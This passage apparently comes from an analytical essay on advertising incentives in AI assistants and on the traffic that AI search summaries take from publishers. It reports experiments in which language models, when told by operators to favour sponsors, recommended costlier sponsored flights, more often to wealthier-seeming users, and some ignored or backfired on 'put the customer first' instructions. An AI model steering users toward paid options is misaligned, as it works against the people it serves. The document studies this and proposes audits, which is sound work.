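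The user's apparent wealth also mattered. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people whose messages suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to people who seemed poorer. The sponsored flight cost a few hundred dollars more but was otherwise comparable, so rich travellers got nothing for the extra money. Part of the gap could still be defended, since that sum matters less to them.

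These experiments measure what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors. They provide no evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini or any other product contains such instructions, and companies have since replaced the models in the table. But the findings make it hard to rely on the model as a safeguard, because an operator could often tilt recommendations with a sentence or two in the system prompt.

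Adverts could also make the rest of the reply worse, but the effect seems small. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve adverts lowered their scores by roughly 2% on some benchmarks.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten newer or smaller models whose weights anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user also asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1%. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the user had also told the model to choose by price. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%, so the table probably added little. The advice is still useful for people who know exactly what they want, but it doesn't help those who don't suspect that a recommendation is sponsored.

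Instructions from the operator worked less well. Telling GPT-4o to act only for the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of instruction often backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which in many cases then recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Operators can't assume that adding "put the customer first" to a prompt that also mentions sponsors will solve the problem.

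The exact rates are uncertain. Three automated judges put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies from the ten models. Maier and colleagues also found that one judge produced a rate of 4.7% when it had too little room to finish its reasoning. Their payday-lender test, in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o scored 200 out of 200, searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would have counted a reply that warned against payday loans as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put such errors below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

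### An audit with matched requests

Edelman and Lai's pairs of searches suggest a general method. If two requests should get the same response but one is worth more to the operator, any consistent difference between the responses is a sign that money, or something closely tied to it, has affected the choice. An auditor could proceed like this:

1. Choose requests where the best response for the user is a close call, since revenue is most likely to change those.
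2. Make two versions of each that differ only in commercial value. An operator can keep the user's words the same and change whether a business is a sponsor. An outsider will usually have to change the wording slightly.
3. Add control pairs with similar changes in wording but no difference in commercial value.
4. Pick the sponsors at random, so that the model's opinion of a brand doesn't look like an effect of payment.
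5. Run each version several times in new sessions, and record whether the system answers, links or hands off. Also record which businesses it names, where it puts the links and whether it discloses payment.
6. Among the pairs that got different responses, count how many moved towards the operator's revenue and how many moved away from it.
7. Have people try both responses for a sample of the pairs that differed, to find out whether users lost anything.

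Suppose an auditor tests 400 pairs and the two responses differ in 60 of them. If money had no effect, about 30 should move towards more revenue and about 30 away from it. If 42 move towards more revenue and 18 away, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The net shift is 24 pairs out of 400, or 6%. If the control pairs also differ 60 times but split 31 to 29, the changes in wording cause some inconsistency but probably not the shift towards revenue.

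The comparison needs a version with no sponsor. Maier and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% for GPT-3.5-turbo and found that it barely affected the choice. With the user's wealth at $50,000, for example, the model recommended the sponsored flight, which was more expensive, 78% of the time at a 1% commission and 82% at 20%. The model seems to have responded to being told that sponsors existed, not to how much they paid. An auditor who varied only the size of the commission might therefore have concluded that the model had no commercial bias.

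Outsiders have a harder job because they can't see or change what the operator earns. They can compare a free account that carries adverts with a paid one that doesn't, but the two may also use different models. They can also test before and after adverts arrive in a country, though the operator may change other things at the same time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of commercial interests as well as changing a single line of the system prompt, so regulators who want a reliable answer will probably need access to the system.

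*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) suggests comparing several replies to the same request. Parts that appear in every reply are more likely to belong to the answer without advertising, while brand names that appear in only some may be promotional. This could work well if the assistant shows different adverts each time, but it would miss a consistent bias, such as a sponsor named in every reply.

An operator can test itself more directly by taking a sample of past requests, setting r to zero and running the rule again. Revenue decided each choice that changes. This test works only if revenue is an explicit term in the rule. A trigger trained on engagement may favour profitable responses even if revenue was never an input, because people who stay longer also see more adverts. The matched pairs could then reveal an effect that nobody intended. An investigator would need internal documents or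 evidence of what the designers knew to establish a motive, but users would be no better off if the bias were accidental.

### What sources lose

The Wikipedia study behind the 15% figure mentioned earlier is a good test of how many visits websites lose when Google answers from their pages. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States some months before it did in India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this gap to compare 52,262 English articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, from October 2023 to August 2024. A burst of interest in a film star or an earthquake should affect several languages, so comparing the same articles partly controls for it.

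English articles each lost about 221 more daily views than the comparison articles, roughly 15% of their earlier traffic. The estimated loss was largest for culture (19.6%) and smallest for science and technology (7.4%). This may be because a line or two is enough for someone who wants an actor's age but not for someone trying to understand an enzyme.

However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method of comparison. Average daily views of the English articles fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a drop of 242, or 17%. Average views of the articles in other languages, weighted by the number of articles in each language, fell from about 153 to 133, a drop of about 21, or 13% or 14%. Overviews account for nearly the whole fall in English views if those articles would otherwise have lost the same number of views as the rest, but for a loss of only about 3.5% of views if they would have lost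 the same percentage. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also got 3.5% from a model based on proportions, and 8.1% from another version that gave more weight to popular articles.

They prefer the 15% figure because advertising income depends on the number of views, and because proportional models can give too much weight to articles that few people read. But a summer lull or a general drift away from Wikipedia would probably take more views from a large edition than from a small one, so the proportional comparison is hard to dismiss, and 15% looks closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle. However, many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and couldn't yet see overviews, so the effect on those who could was probably larger than any of these averages.

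The choice of model also changes the estimated financial loss. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher that carried advertising and lost as many views as these articles did would lose $36 million to $102 million a year. With the 3.5% figure, the loss would be about a quarter of that.

Wikipedia carries no adverts, but it depends on volunteers, and the study cites earlier research which found that contributors had less reason to write when their audience was smaller. Losing readers can hurt commercial publishers faster. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews didn't reach all US users until May 2024, so they can't explain all of that fall.

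These losses matter to users in the long run because an assistant depends on people writing the pages it draws on. No single answer does noticeable damage. If an overview saves a user 30 seconds and a local newspaper loses one visit, the exchange looks well worth it every time, until the newspaper stops sending a reporter to council meetings. After that, the assistant can neither answer questions about the council nor point to a page that does. An operator that evaluates each request separately will always miss this harm.

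### Opt-outs and competition cases

Regulators have started to deal with the publishers' complaint. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in its AI search features, including whether publishers can refuse that use without losing their place in ordinary search. The UK's opt-out for publishers followed in June 2026, and Turkey issued an interim order in October. An interim order can limit damage while a case continues, which matters because a small publisher may not survive years of litigation. Neither an interim order nor the opening of an investigation is a final ruling that Google broke the law.

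An opt-out is useful only if a site that uses it keeps its ordinary search listing, because losing that listing would hurt most publishers far more than an overview does. Even a well-designed opt-out may change little if publishers must each decide separately. Suppose ten websites cover the same topic and each would get 100 visits a day if Google showed no overview. An overview cuts this to 60, but a site it cites gets another five visits from the link. These proportions are close to what Agarwal and Sen found.

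| What the ten sites do | Visits to a site that opts out | Visits to a site that stays in |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in | – | 65 |
| One opts out | 60 | About 65 |
| All opt out | 100 | – |

A site that leaves on its own loses five visits, because Google can still write the overview from the other nine. All ten would be better off if they left together, but each does better by staying in as long as the others do, so a right to opt out doesn't solve the problem.

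The objection is weaker for publishers with something unique. If only one newspaper attended a council meeting, Google has nothing else to summarise, and the opt-out gives the newspaper bargaining power. That power lasts only until another site rewrites the story and allows Google to use its version. A publisher of recipes or film facts has almost none, since hundreds of other sites can supply the same information.

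Payment could work better for replaceable sources. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention Shapley values, a method from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose an overview earns ten cents and either of two pages would have been enough to write it. Removing one page changes nothing, so neither publisher gains leverage by threatening to leave. The Shapley method gives each of them five cents, because each page adds ten cents when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Measuring what a page added to a reply is hard, particularly if the model wrote the text mostly from its training and found the links afterwards.

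Regulators could also let publishers negotiate as a group, or require Google to get permission before using a page instead of leaving publishers to refuse. Either change would make many sites more likely to act together. Users might then lose some useful summaries, and might get worse ones if careful publishers leave and Google fills the gap with weaker pages. An operator should therefore recheck its accuracy and thresholds when many sources withdraw.

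A regulator wouldn't have to wait for publishers' annual accounts to test whether an opt-out helps. It could have Google hide overviews for a random share of the searches where a participating site ranks, and compare visits to that site with and without them. If visits recover when the overview is hidden but not when the site is just left out of it, individual opt-outs aren't enough.
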